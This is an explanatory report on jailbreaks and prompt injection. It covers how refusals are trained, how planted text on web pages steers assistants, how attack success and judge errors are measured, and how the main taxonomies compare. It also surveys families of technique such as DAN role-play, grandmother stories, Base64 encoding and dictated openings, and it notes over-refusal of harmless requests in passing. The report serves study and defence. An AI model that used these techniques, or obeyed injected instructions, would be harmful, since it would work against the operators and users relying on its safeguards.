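# Jailbreaks and prompt injection in story form: why role-play, fiction and rewording get past language models' safeguards

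## How chatbots are made to refuse, and two ways of attacking them

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer. Since late 2022, users and researchers have repeatedly found that a model that refuses a plainly worded request may grant it when it is reworded or presented as role-play, a story or a poem. An input that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should have prevented is called a jailbreak. A related attack, prompt injection, puts instructions into the text a model works on, so that the model acts against the people who run it or use it. Both attacks use ordinary language, and an attacker can try either without seeing the model's code. No current system is immune, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*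 (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office.

### From raw text to refusals

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer runs it over an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code and has it guess each next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. To guess well, the model has to learn grammar and facts, as well as how stories go and how different kinds of characters talk. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, as on an exam paper. It has no settled habit of refusing, and it may have learned whatever dangerous information the collection contained.

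To turn this into a chatbot that answers questions, the developer trains it further on example requests paired with good answers. The developer then usually applies reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly.

Safety training uses much the same methods with different examples, including harmful requests paired with refusals and comparisons in which the raters favour the refusal. Developers also add harmless requests that sound alarming, because a model trained only on refusals starts to decline innocent questions, such as ones about kitchen knives. This is called over-refusal. Many developers mix these examples into the instruction training instead of running safety training as a separate stage.

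Safety training of this kind changes how likely the model is to give an answer, but does not reliably remove the knowledge behind it. The developer can also train the model on only a finite number of requests, so its behaviour on all the others depends on how well it generalises. The two standard explanations of jailbreaks start from these limits. One is competing objectives, where a prompt brings helpfulness into conflict with safety, and the other is mismatched generalisation, where the model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training did not cover.

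Two further layers surround the trained model. One is the system prompt, a text that the operator (the company running the chatbot) places before the conversation, with rules about tone, topics and forbidden subjects. The model receives it in the same stream of tokens as the user's message, with markers separating the two. Operators like system prompts because they can change them in an afternoon, while retraining takes far longer. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that it had largely dealt with some child-safety problems in new Claude models by updating the system prompt on its own website, and that it was working on a training fix for later releases.

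Safeguard classifiers are separate models that check what goes in or comes out and can block it. GAO lists filtering user instructions, using a second AI system to detect attacks, and human feedback among the mitigations that NIST, the US standards institute, has identified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, but Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Such safeguards can also affect harmless work. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the earlier Claude Fable 5 on a set of ordinary benchmarks, the system handed roughly 8% of the tasks, most of them science questions, to an older model.

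A claim that "the model" resisted an attack can therefore refer to the weights alone or to the whole arrangement. The safety index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) mixes the two. The firm tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs openly downloadable ones on its own machines without any classifier. The results fairly reflect what an attacker would meet in each case, but they are a poor basis for comparing the safety training of the two groups.

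### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get an answer that the model's rules forbid. In prompt injection, text given to the model contains instructions that work against the operator or the user.

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) explains the difference in a blog post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He had popularised the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes part of the input. By his test, an attack is prompt injection only if an application concatenates trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from somewhere else, and the untrusted text changes what the application does.

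The two attacks also differ in the harm they can do. According to Willison, the usual harm from a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot. The worst is real help with a crime, but Willison had heard of no actual case by March 2024. The harm from prompt injection depends on what the application can do. A translation program that starts talking like a pirate hurts nobody, but an assistant that can read and send email might forward confidential figures to a stranger. Willison's assessment of jailbreaks is now more out of date than the distinction between the two attacks, because models can help with far more than they could in 2024.

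Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the application, and indirect when the text is in a document, email or web page that the model will read for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. In one case, the chatbot sat in a web browser's sidebar and could read the open page. Text on that page, invisible to the user, changed the chatbot's behaviour even though the user had typed nothing unusual. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program, because the model takes in data and instructions in the same form.

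Jailbreaking and prompt injection are not always distinct. Greshake and colleagues used "prompt injection" broadly enough to include a user getting around content restrictions. Willison also concedes that the two overlap a good deal, because many chatbots keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, and a user who talks the model out of those rules has jailbroken it through prompt injection.

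### An unpublished detective novel

From here on, this report uses a harmless example. A publisher runs a chatbot to promote a detective novel that comes out next spring. The chatbot has the manuscript and can discuss the setting, the characters and the author. The publisher has trained it to refuse questions about the ending, repeated the rule in the system prompt, and added a classifier that checks each answer. If a reader asks outright who the murderer is, the chatbot politely refuses to say.

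Narrative framing places the request inside a role, story, game or other invented setting. The reader might ask the chatbot to play the book's detective telling a grandchild how the case ended. The reader hasn't explicitly asked for a spoiler, but the chatbot has to give one to play the part faithfully.

In synonym substitution, the reader replaces the words a safeguard may react to and keeps the rest of the sentence, such as by writing "culprit" for "murderer" or "last chapter" for "ending". Paraphrase rewords the whole request while keeping what it asks for. For example, the reader could ask which member of the household leaves in a police car on the final page.

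All of these are jailbreaks, since the reader wants the secret and is working against the rule. If the reader instead typed a passage made to look like new orders from the publisher, that would be direct prompt injection. Indirect prompt injection would be possible if the chatbot could also look up early reviews on the web. Someone could plant a line in a review telling chatbots to give away the ending, and a second reader who asks only whether the reviews are good would then have the book spoiled.

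### Scoring an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced a harmful answer:

attack success rate = attempts judged successful ÷ all attempts

If the publisher's chatbot reveals the murderer's name in 35 of 100 role-play requests, the success rate is 35%. To measure how much the role-play contributed, we also need the rate for the same request in plain prose, which the formula doesn't include. The role-play adds five percentage points if the chatbot also reveals the name in 30 of 100 direct requests, and all 35 if it never does.

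The baseline also exposes bad test questions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a well-known comparison of jailbreaks that used 160 supposedly harmful requests. Its plain baseline already scored between 31% and 52%, depending on the model. Many of the requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, so answering the other nine is not clearly a failure.

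A low attack success rate can be misleading, because a chatbot that refuses every message scores zero. Artificial Analysis therefore combines how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests with how often it properly answers harmless requests of the same type, giving more weight to the refusals.

Researchers also have to decide which answers count as harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that checking for a list of tell-tale phrases isn't enough, because a harmful answer can take any wording. People judge answers well, but a large study may produce hundreds of thousands of them, so most researchers use a judge model. This is a language model that receives the request and the answer and labels the answer safe or unsafe.

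Judge models make two kinds of mistake: they flag harmless answers and they pass harmful ones. Chouldechova and colleagues write the effect as an equation. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The rate a study can expect to report is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose an attack works 5% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The reported rate would be 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 14%, nearly three times the true rate. The judge's two error rates can also vary from one chatbot to the next, so two equally safe chatbots can get quite different scores from the same judge.

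Measured error rates are large. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested a purpose-built classifier and three general chat models as judges. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. The chat models flagged few harmless answers but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones, so the same set of answers would yield very different attack success rates depending on the judge. Adding innocent-sounding framing around an unchanged harmful text reversed the chat models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. This is especially worrying for research on story-form attacks, where the answer often comes inside a story.

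*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found errors mostly in the other direction, with judges overstating the success of several popular attacks. It compared four judge models with 6,642 human labels and found that their average accuracy was only slightly above chance. The sample was hard to judge, though, because the researchers saved labour by giving human readers only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged. This excluded easy refusals and any harmful answers that judge had missed. Readers marked an answer as harmful if it went along with the request, even if its content was wrong or it was framed as fiction.

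### One try or many

A chatbot normally picks each token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. The same message can meet a refusal on Monday and an answer on Tuesday. If one try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 5%, twenty tries give 1 − 0.95^20, about 64%. Even at 0.3% per try, a thousand tries give about 95%.

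Studies that ignore this compare different things. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 answers per request to choose from and the older one had a single answer. In their own test on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, they sent each harmful request 50 times without disguise, at a setting that makes answers more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier comparison had reached 88% on that model, with about 50 tries and a slightly different judge, and most of the others stayed below 60%. If a story needs 50 tries, its success can be credited to the story only if it exceeds the success of asking plainly 50 times.

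Attempts are often not independent, and the formula is then misleading. If the model is set to always pick the most probable token, the same message should get the same answer each time, so repeating it gains nothing. Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose half the questions about the novel succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 5%, but twenty tries at each question succeed on about 44% of them instead of 64%. Other departures from independence raise the figure, most of all when an attacker reads each refusal and improves the next attempt. An operator who notices and closes the account lowers it.

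VentureBeat reported Anthropic's own results for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 when the model operated a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, that figure would have passed 98% by the twentieth attempt. The most likely reason it was lower is that in some test situations the attack kept failing almost no matter how often it was repeated.

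People differ as much as requests do. For a public contest in November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 5.7 million attempts, counted as user messages, of which 2.8% broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded, although they sent more than 1,200 messages each on average. If every message had had an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically all of them would have succeeded. Skill and persistence presumably varied widely, and messages in the same conversation are hardly independent tries.

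*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a system reliably. Of the four systems FAR.AI tested in July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

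## How red teams classify the techniques

A red team attacks a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. For language models, the attackers may be the developer's own staff, hired specialists, government institutes, contest entrants or hobbyists. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used attacks from outsiders who had reported flaws through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, experts at the British and American government institutes, and academics.

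Much of the early work came from hobbyists. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the weeks after ChatGPT came out. Their employers ranged from Microsoft and Google to a cannabis farm. Most did it in their own time, typically out of curiosity or for fun, and the non-professionals usually spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack. They had no agreed name for the activity: six called it "prompt engineering", four called it "red teaming", and others suggested "scrying", "alchemy" and "spellcasting". Inie and colleagues chose "red teaming" and reserved it for attacks that people make by hand and without malice. The requirement that attacks be made by hand has not lasted, because programs now carry out some of them.

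The main reason to classify attacks is to let a red team see whether its two hundred prompts test different techniques or repeat the same one. A classification also lets testers try the same range of attacks on two models, and lets people who report incidents use the same name for the same event. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI builds a minimum standard for safeguards on this basis, with a set of popular jailbreak techniques and systematic ways of combining them. FAR.AI says that a model that fails is behind the best current practice, but that one that passes may still be insecure because the set leaves out some methods and some kinds of harm.

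### What the public schemes sort by

NIST (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls. An attacker may want to disable the system, make it work against its purpose, extract private information, or get round the restrictions on its use. NIST calls the last of these misuse enablement and treats it as specific to generative AI. An attacker may control the training data, the model itself, the queries sent to it, or outside resources such as web pages that the system reads. In these terms, a typical jailbreak comes from a user who controls only the queries and wants to enable misuse. For indirect prompt injection, the attacker must control an outside resource.

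NIST considers the wording of a prompt only at a lower level of its classification, where it groups manual methods under the two standard explanations of jailbreaks. Competing objectives covers role-play, telling the model not to refuse, and imposing a writing style on it. Mismatched generalisation covers synonym substitution, codes, and translation into less common languages. Alongside the manual methods, NIST lists two other groups, one for mathematical optimisation and one for attacks in which a second model writes the prompts. These groups describe how the attacker found the prompt, so a role-play prompt written by a program would fit in two places.

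MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, kept by the American non-profit MITRE. It is organised by the stages of an attack, from gathering information about the target to the final damage. This helps a security team reconstruct an incident, but is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a story works better than a cipher as a jailbreak. The catalogue also includes case reports. NIST cites one that involved no prompt, in which attackers submitted many slightly different samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that the threat intelligence service VirusTotal would misclassify the family.

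OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published the third edition of its ranked list of risks for developers of language-model applications in August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, the risk from systems with more access or freedom to act than they should have. The other seven include supply chain risks, misinformation and improper output handling. Neither jailbreaks nor role-play has its own entry. This fits the guide's aim, which Cyber Security News describes as limiting the damage from a fooled model instead of trying to build one that cannot be fooled. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also expanded the list's mappings to NIST and ATLAS, which should help people translate between the schemes.

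The industry consortium MLCommons has a classification scheme for building tests. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that lists of risks like NIST's and OWASP's are too coarse for this purpose. Such lists can put a role-play prompt and an encoded prompt under the same risk, and the test result then doesn't show which defence failed. This criticism fits OWASP's list better than NIST's, whose lower level separates the two. The MLCommons scheme sorts attacks by how the attacker alters a single prompt. It has four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and each prompt must go under exactly one mechanism.

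That rule makes the counts add up, but it has drawbacks. The scheme leaves out attacks that take several turns, indirect injection and, for now, prompts that combine several techniques when none of them clearly dominates. It also splits narrative framing between two families. In the February paper, Maple and colleagues put assigned personas in the family of direct overrides, but put scenarios built around a request in a family for how a prompt is composed.

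Inie and colleagues identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques from attackers' own accounts of what they were doing. Their working notes include labels for fictional conversations and fictional environments, as well as for persuasion, urgency and distraction. The researchers mostly don't say how many people used each technique. In this kind of interview study, a method that one person uses is as interesting as one that everybody uses, so the list is useful for finding techniques to test but doesn't show how common they are.

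### Eight families of technique

The table draws on these schemes and on the contest study discussed below.

| Family | What the attacker does | Weakness it is thought to use |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and invented settings | Places the request inside a character, story, game or other invented setting | Following instructions and staying in character compete with refusing |
| Persuasion and claimed authority | Argues, flatters, applies pressure or claims a special status | The model has learned patterns of social influence from human writing, and cannot check who is typing |
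| Style and paraphrase | Keeps the request but changes its words, grammar or tone | Safety training covered other wordings |
| Encoding and translation | Puts the request into a code, an altered spelling or a less common language | The model can read forms that its safety training hardly covered |
| Spreading a request over several turns | Approaches the request through a series of harmless-looking messages | No single message gives the aim away, and the model tends to go along with the conversation so far |
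| Flooding the context | Fills the input with very long text or with many examples of a model complying | The model imitates patterns in its input and may behave unpredictably near its length limit |
| Automated search | Has a program generate, test and improve prompts | Safety training leaves gaps, and a program can try far more inputs than a person |
| Indirect injection | Plants instructions in a page, file or email that the model will read | Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel |

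The last column gives the usual explanations, some of which have much better support than others. The boundaries between categories are partly a matter of judgement. NIST puts an imposed writing style under competing objectives and swapped synonyms under mismatched generalisation, although both change the wording of a request. Automated search is a way of finding prompts, and the prompts it finds may belong in any other row.

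Two schemes can also use the same name for different techniques. In NIST's scheme, data poisoning means tampering with the data that a developer trains a model on. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) uses "data poisoning attacks" for gradual escalation over several turns, long series of bad examples and false facts planted in a conversation, none of which changes the training data. Figures for "data poisoning" from the two schemes are therefore not comparable.

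### One attack, several labels

Real attacks often combine families, which makes them harder to count by family. GAO noted in December 2025 that developers had programmed systems to stop the best-known role-play attack, but that role-play could still succeed, particularly when combined with other techniques.

Suppose a reader writes in Welsh to the publisher's chatbot from the first section, claims to be the book's editor and asks it to play the detective explaining the case. Giarrusso and colleagues would record three families: an invented role, persuasion and encoding, which in their scheme includes less common languages. NIST has separate categories for the role and the Welsh, but its list of manual methods has none for the false claim to be the editor. An MLCommons coder would have to pick the dominant technique or set the prompt aside. On OWASP's list, the attack would probably count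 as prompt injection for its method and sensitive information disclosure for its result.

If a hundred readers all did this, the first scheme would record role-play in 100% of the attacks. A scheme with one label per prompt could record it in anywhere from zero to 100%, depending on which technique the coder thought mattered most.

Coders can disagree even when they share a scheme. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5, now an old model, 91 conversations in which an attack had succeeded and asked it to name the techniques responsible. With their scheme in its instructions, GPT-5 found on average 26% of the technique families that the human annotators had marked and 20% of the more specific techniques. Without the scheme, it found 22% and 14%. Some of the gap may be because GPT-5 did not see the chatbot's final answer. Still, a study that used GPT-5 to label its attacks would have reported quite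 different shares from one that used these annotators.

The same model did much better at the simpler task of deciding whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 65.9% of the 91 cases without the scheme and 78.0% with it. Because all 91 were jailbreaks, the test could not show whether the scheme also led GPT-5 to flag innocent users.

### How often attackers use a story

Descriptions of jailbreaking commonly say attackers "often" use role-play or fiction. Among the available counts, the best support for this comes from a contest that Giarrusso and colleagues ran at Sapienza University of Rome. In two-hour sessions, 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Their nine tasks included getting the model to give biased or harmful answers, reveal a hidden word and disclose parts of its system prompt. Of their 1,364 conversations, 185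 succeeded.

Role-play and fictional scenarios were the largest family, appearing in 696 conversations (51.0%). Attacks that gave the model conflicting goals came next, with 624. Persuasion appeared in 250 and encoding in 139. These figures add up to more than the total because most conversations had several labels.

So "often" is fair for this contest, but the 51.0% includes attacks that barely count as stories, such as presenting a request as academic research or a controlled experiment. Role-play in the narrower sense occurred 331 times in combination with other techniques, and in 240 of those, students asked the model to play a different AI rather than a character in a plot. The contest also favoured methods that a person can make up and type within two hours. Students with a week and a computing budget might well have relied more on automated search.

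By contrast, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* used ciphers to disguise the model's input and output. The other nine included role-play, prompt injection and automatically found strings of characters, so at most about a third of the 28 could have used role-play as their main device. Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. Ciphers suit such attacks because they may hide the text from a separate classifier as well as from the model's own safety training, while a story leaves the harmful content readable.

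That collection has its own bias. The researchers chose the 28 techniques to cover a broad range, and every one could be applied to a new request by filling in a template, without a language model's help. Templates suit ciphers very well, but they suit stories less well if each request needs a new one. The figure of 19 out of 28 therefore describes this test set and is weak evidence of how often attackers in general use ciphers.

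Collections of prompts from the internet are also limited to what people chose to post. Inie and colleagues describe an early study that sorted 78 prompts from a single website into ten patterns. The people they interviewed themselves borrowed heavily from one another, and one put the active community on Twitter at no more than about a dozen people. If one of them posts a good role-play prompt and others publish variations, a collector may count the same idea many times. Maple and colleagues warn in their February paper that widely publicised styles can dominate test collections for this reason, and that less visible methods such as encoding may then be under-represented. Their own procedure has some of the same bias, because they searched the research literature systematically but also included attacks that had attracted substantial press coverage or spread quickly among practitioners.

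Contest rules can also skew a sample. HackAPrompt, a public contest, collected some 600,000 adversarial prompts, but nearly all of them aimed to make the model print one fixed boastful phrase. Inie and colleagues ask whether this goal influenced the entrants' strategies, and it very likely did. To get a particular phrase out of a model, an attacker has to override its instructions, and a plausible story about why someone needs dangerous information helps little with that.

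Incident records cover events outside tests, but they are the least informative about stories. For the 2026 list, OWASP's team gathered 7,714 AI-related security incidents from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify, as Cyber Security News reported. The team gave these records about 25% of the weight in the ranking and a practitioner vote about 75%. Prompt injection came first even though relatively few recorded incidents involved it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Practitioners may be overrating the danger, or the records may miss most cases because a victim has to notice an injection and report it before it can enter a database. OWASP's categories are types of risk, so the ranking doesn't show how many of the injections used a narrative.

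Together, the counts support the modest claim that people who write their attacks by hand often use a role or a pretext, at least against a lightly defended model. I would not estimate a percentage for attacks in general.

### Common and effective are different things

A technique can be popular because it is easy. In the Sapienza contest, attacks with role-play or fictional scenarios succeeded 15.1% of the time. By subtraction, 80 of the other 668 conversations succeeded, or 12.0%. This small advantage could come from which tasks the students used role-play on, since the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Requests with no technique succeeded in 7 of 110 cases, or 6.4%. Ready-made strings of text that earlier researchers had found by automated search had the highest success rate, 23.5%, but students used them in only 51 conversations.

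Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found a much larger difference. They gave eight openly downloadable models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then altered with jailbreak techniques. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the altered ones. The rate was 35.7% for role-play and templates and 32.8% for requests wrapped in a structured format. Encoding, direct overrides and the two categories of altered wording all had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, only slightly above the rate for plain requests.

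The low figures for encoding may reflect a failure to understand the requests rather than good safety training. Maple and colleagues point out that a model gives a harmless answer when it cannot decode the message. A more capable model might understand it and comply. Results also varied widely around the averages. The three smaller models became about 21 percentage points less safe under attack, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to the altered requests than to the plain ones.

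The 35.7% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often role-play succeeds in general. MLCommons used twelve attacks to cover eight categories, so a category's figure may rest on only one or two attacks, each applied to many requests. It does not disclose which attacks it used, so that developers cannot tune their models to them. It also left out the results for "Content Framing & Deception" because the automatic judge could not handle the attack properly. Judging by its name, that category may well include other uses of invented settings.

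The judge also made errors when checked against human labels, passing 16.4% of the harmful answers as safe and flagging 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. Those error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report that much harm even if every answer were safe, and the overall figure was only 18.65%. The answers used to check the judge were presumably harder to classify than average. Maple and colleagues say that narrative answers are among the difficult ones, which makes the 35.7% figure for role-play less certain. That figure is far enough above the 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding, overrides and altered wording that role-play probably did work better on these models, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

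## Role-play and invented worlds, 2022 to 2025

Role-play was the first kind of jailbreak the general public heard about. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users were sharing prompts that told it to play a second AI called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which supposedly did not have to obey OpenAI's rules. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), which studied how 92 people wrote jailbreaks, cites CNBC coverage of DAN from 6 February 2023.

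The "grandmother" prompts followed in spring 2023. The user asked the chatbot to speak as a late grandmother telling a bedtime story, which was meant to include the forbidden information. The grandmother was presented as a kind person who knew the information, rather than as a character without rules like DAN.

### What people shared, and how well it worked

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The 14 sources were Reddit forums, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. They counted 1,405 of the prompts (9.3%) as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labelled them that way. Of the 803 accounts that shared these jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and one Discord user posted 36 in 250 days.

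Many of the prompts were variations on the same text. Shen and colleagues grouped them by how many small edits it would take to turn one into another. This gave 131 groups, only 11 of which had nine or more prompts. The original DAN and its near copies formed the earliest and most widely spread group. Its first prompt dates from 8 January 2023, and the group stopped spreading after October. Later groups combined the role with other devices, such as false claims about the model's settings, and one asked for answers in the form of a narrative. Most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, so it is hard for a filter to block one kind without the other.

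To measure how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 large groups and combined them with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They sent each combination five times, for 107,250 attempts (55 × 390 × 5), and tested six models.

| Model | Plain questions answered | Average with a jailbreak prompt | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
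| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The first column is high because the policy also covered legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, and models readily answered many of those questions. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the lobbying questions when asked plainly but only 89.6% with a jailbreak prompt, since some of the prompts distracted it or deterred it from answering. In 2026, Maple and colleagues similarly found that their jailbreaks lowered the rate of unsafe answers to requests for sexual content from 20.3% to 17.7%. Jailbreaks have a much clearer effect where the model normally refuses. For questions about illegal activity, they raised GPT-3.5's answer rate from 5.3% to 51.7%, and the most effective prompt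 got an answer every time.

Those figures are for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was almost the same in the June version, at 67.1%, but fell to 10.3% in the November version. Plain questions succeeded as often as before (41.6%), so the model had not become stricter in general. Shen and colleagues then attached some of the jailbreak prompts that no longer worked to harmless questions, including a trivial sum, and the model still refused. OpenAI had apparently added a defence that reacted to the jailbreak text itself, whatever the question. When the researchers used software to paraphrase the prompts or add typing errors, the average success rate rose to between 27% and 39%.

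These scores are now out of date. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested fixed templates, including role-play and ciphers, in roughly 50,000 attempts against each of three Anthropic models. At most 0.2% succeeded. The study counted a success only if four of five judge models agreed, so it may have missed some, but not enough to bring the rate close to those of 2023. At least one other technique still had a double-digit success rate against each model, and most of the remaining weaknesses were to adaptive attacks.

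Models that anyone can download often have weaker safeguards. Role-play was among the most effective techniques in the MLCommons test of such models, and the persona study described below found even higher success rates on three others. A prompt copied from a 2023 forum post will probably fail against a leading commercial system, but role-play itself still works on some models in use.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

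In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed the two explanations that most later work starts from. They tested 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests. The requests were taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, so the developers could already have trained against similar ones. The researchers labelled each answer by hand as a refusal, on-topic or unclear, but did not check whether the on-topic answers were accurate.

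Competing objectives is the idea that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and that a prompt can make refusal conflict with the first two goals. Wei and colleagues tested this by building attacks and then changing the part they expected to make each one succeed. One attack told the model to begin its answer with an agreeable opening. Models have learned to follow harmless-looking instructions of this kind, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening. The attack worked on 22% of the requests with GPT-4, compared with 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting and 3% for the plain request. Another attack set style rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. It worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules.

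These are small numbers, since 22% of 32 requests is seven and 6% is two. The second comparison, eight against none, is more convincing. On Claude v1.3, the dictated opening never worked and the style rules worked on 16% of requests. Wei and colleagues think DAN relies on the same conflict, because it gives the model dense instructions for playing the part and dictates how each answer starts.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training. The main test was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had learned it in pretraining, and encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read the encoded requests, so it gave on-topic answers to only 3% of them, and 91% of its answers were unclear. Wei and colleagues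 also classed synonym substitution, translation and unusual output formats as mismatched generalisation.

The evidence for mismatched generalisation is less direct. A proper control would compare two copies of a model, only one of which had received safety training on encoded requests. Outsiders could not run this test on commercial models or find out what the models' safety training contained. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

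Combinations of simple techniques did best, with success rates of up to 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. An attacker who could use whichever of 28 methods worked on a given request succeeded on all 32 requests with every model. That attacker had 28 tries at each request, but repeating a plain request 28 times would have gained little, because the researchers had set the models to choose the most probable token each time. The two best combinations also succeeded on 86% to 93% of another 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks.

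The most effective role-play prompt from a popular sharing site worked on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4, but on none with Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues write that all role-play attacks failed on Claude, although their results show that one variant worked on 9% of the requests. They found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless control request when it came inside these prompts, just as GPT-3.5 later refused the sum. In both cases, the developer seems to have taught the model to recognise a well-known kind of prompt, which also blocked some harmless uses, and other methods still worked.

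### Would a larger model be safer?

Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger would not by itself fix either failure. For competing objectives, they point to the formula behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on. In simplified form, training raises this total:

reward − β × drift from the earlier model + γ × success at predicting pretraining text

The reward comes from the model that predicts human preferences, and a good refusal raises it. The second term penalises the chatbot for moving too far from the model it started as, and the third keeps it good at continuing ordinary text. The developer chooses the weights β and γ. A refusal with a high reward may still score lower overall than an answer that does better on the other two terms, and adding parameters or data does not remove this trade-off from the formula.

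The argument shows that there is a trade-off, but not how often the other terms outweigh safety. If the reward for refusing were large enough, it could outweigh them in nearly every case the developer trained on. Safety would then depend heavily on which cases those were, which is the other explanation.

Wei and colleagues argue that scale can make mismatched generalisation worse. A larger model can decode more codes and follow more unusual instructions, and safety training has to cover each new ability. GPT-4 was vulnerable to prompts encoded in Base64 partly because it could decode them. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter cannot flag a message in a code it cannot process.

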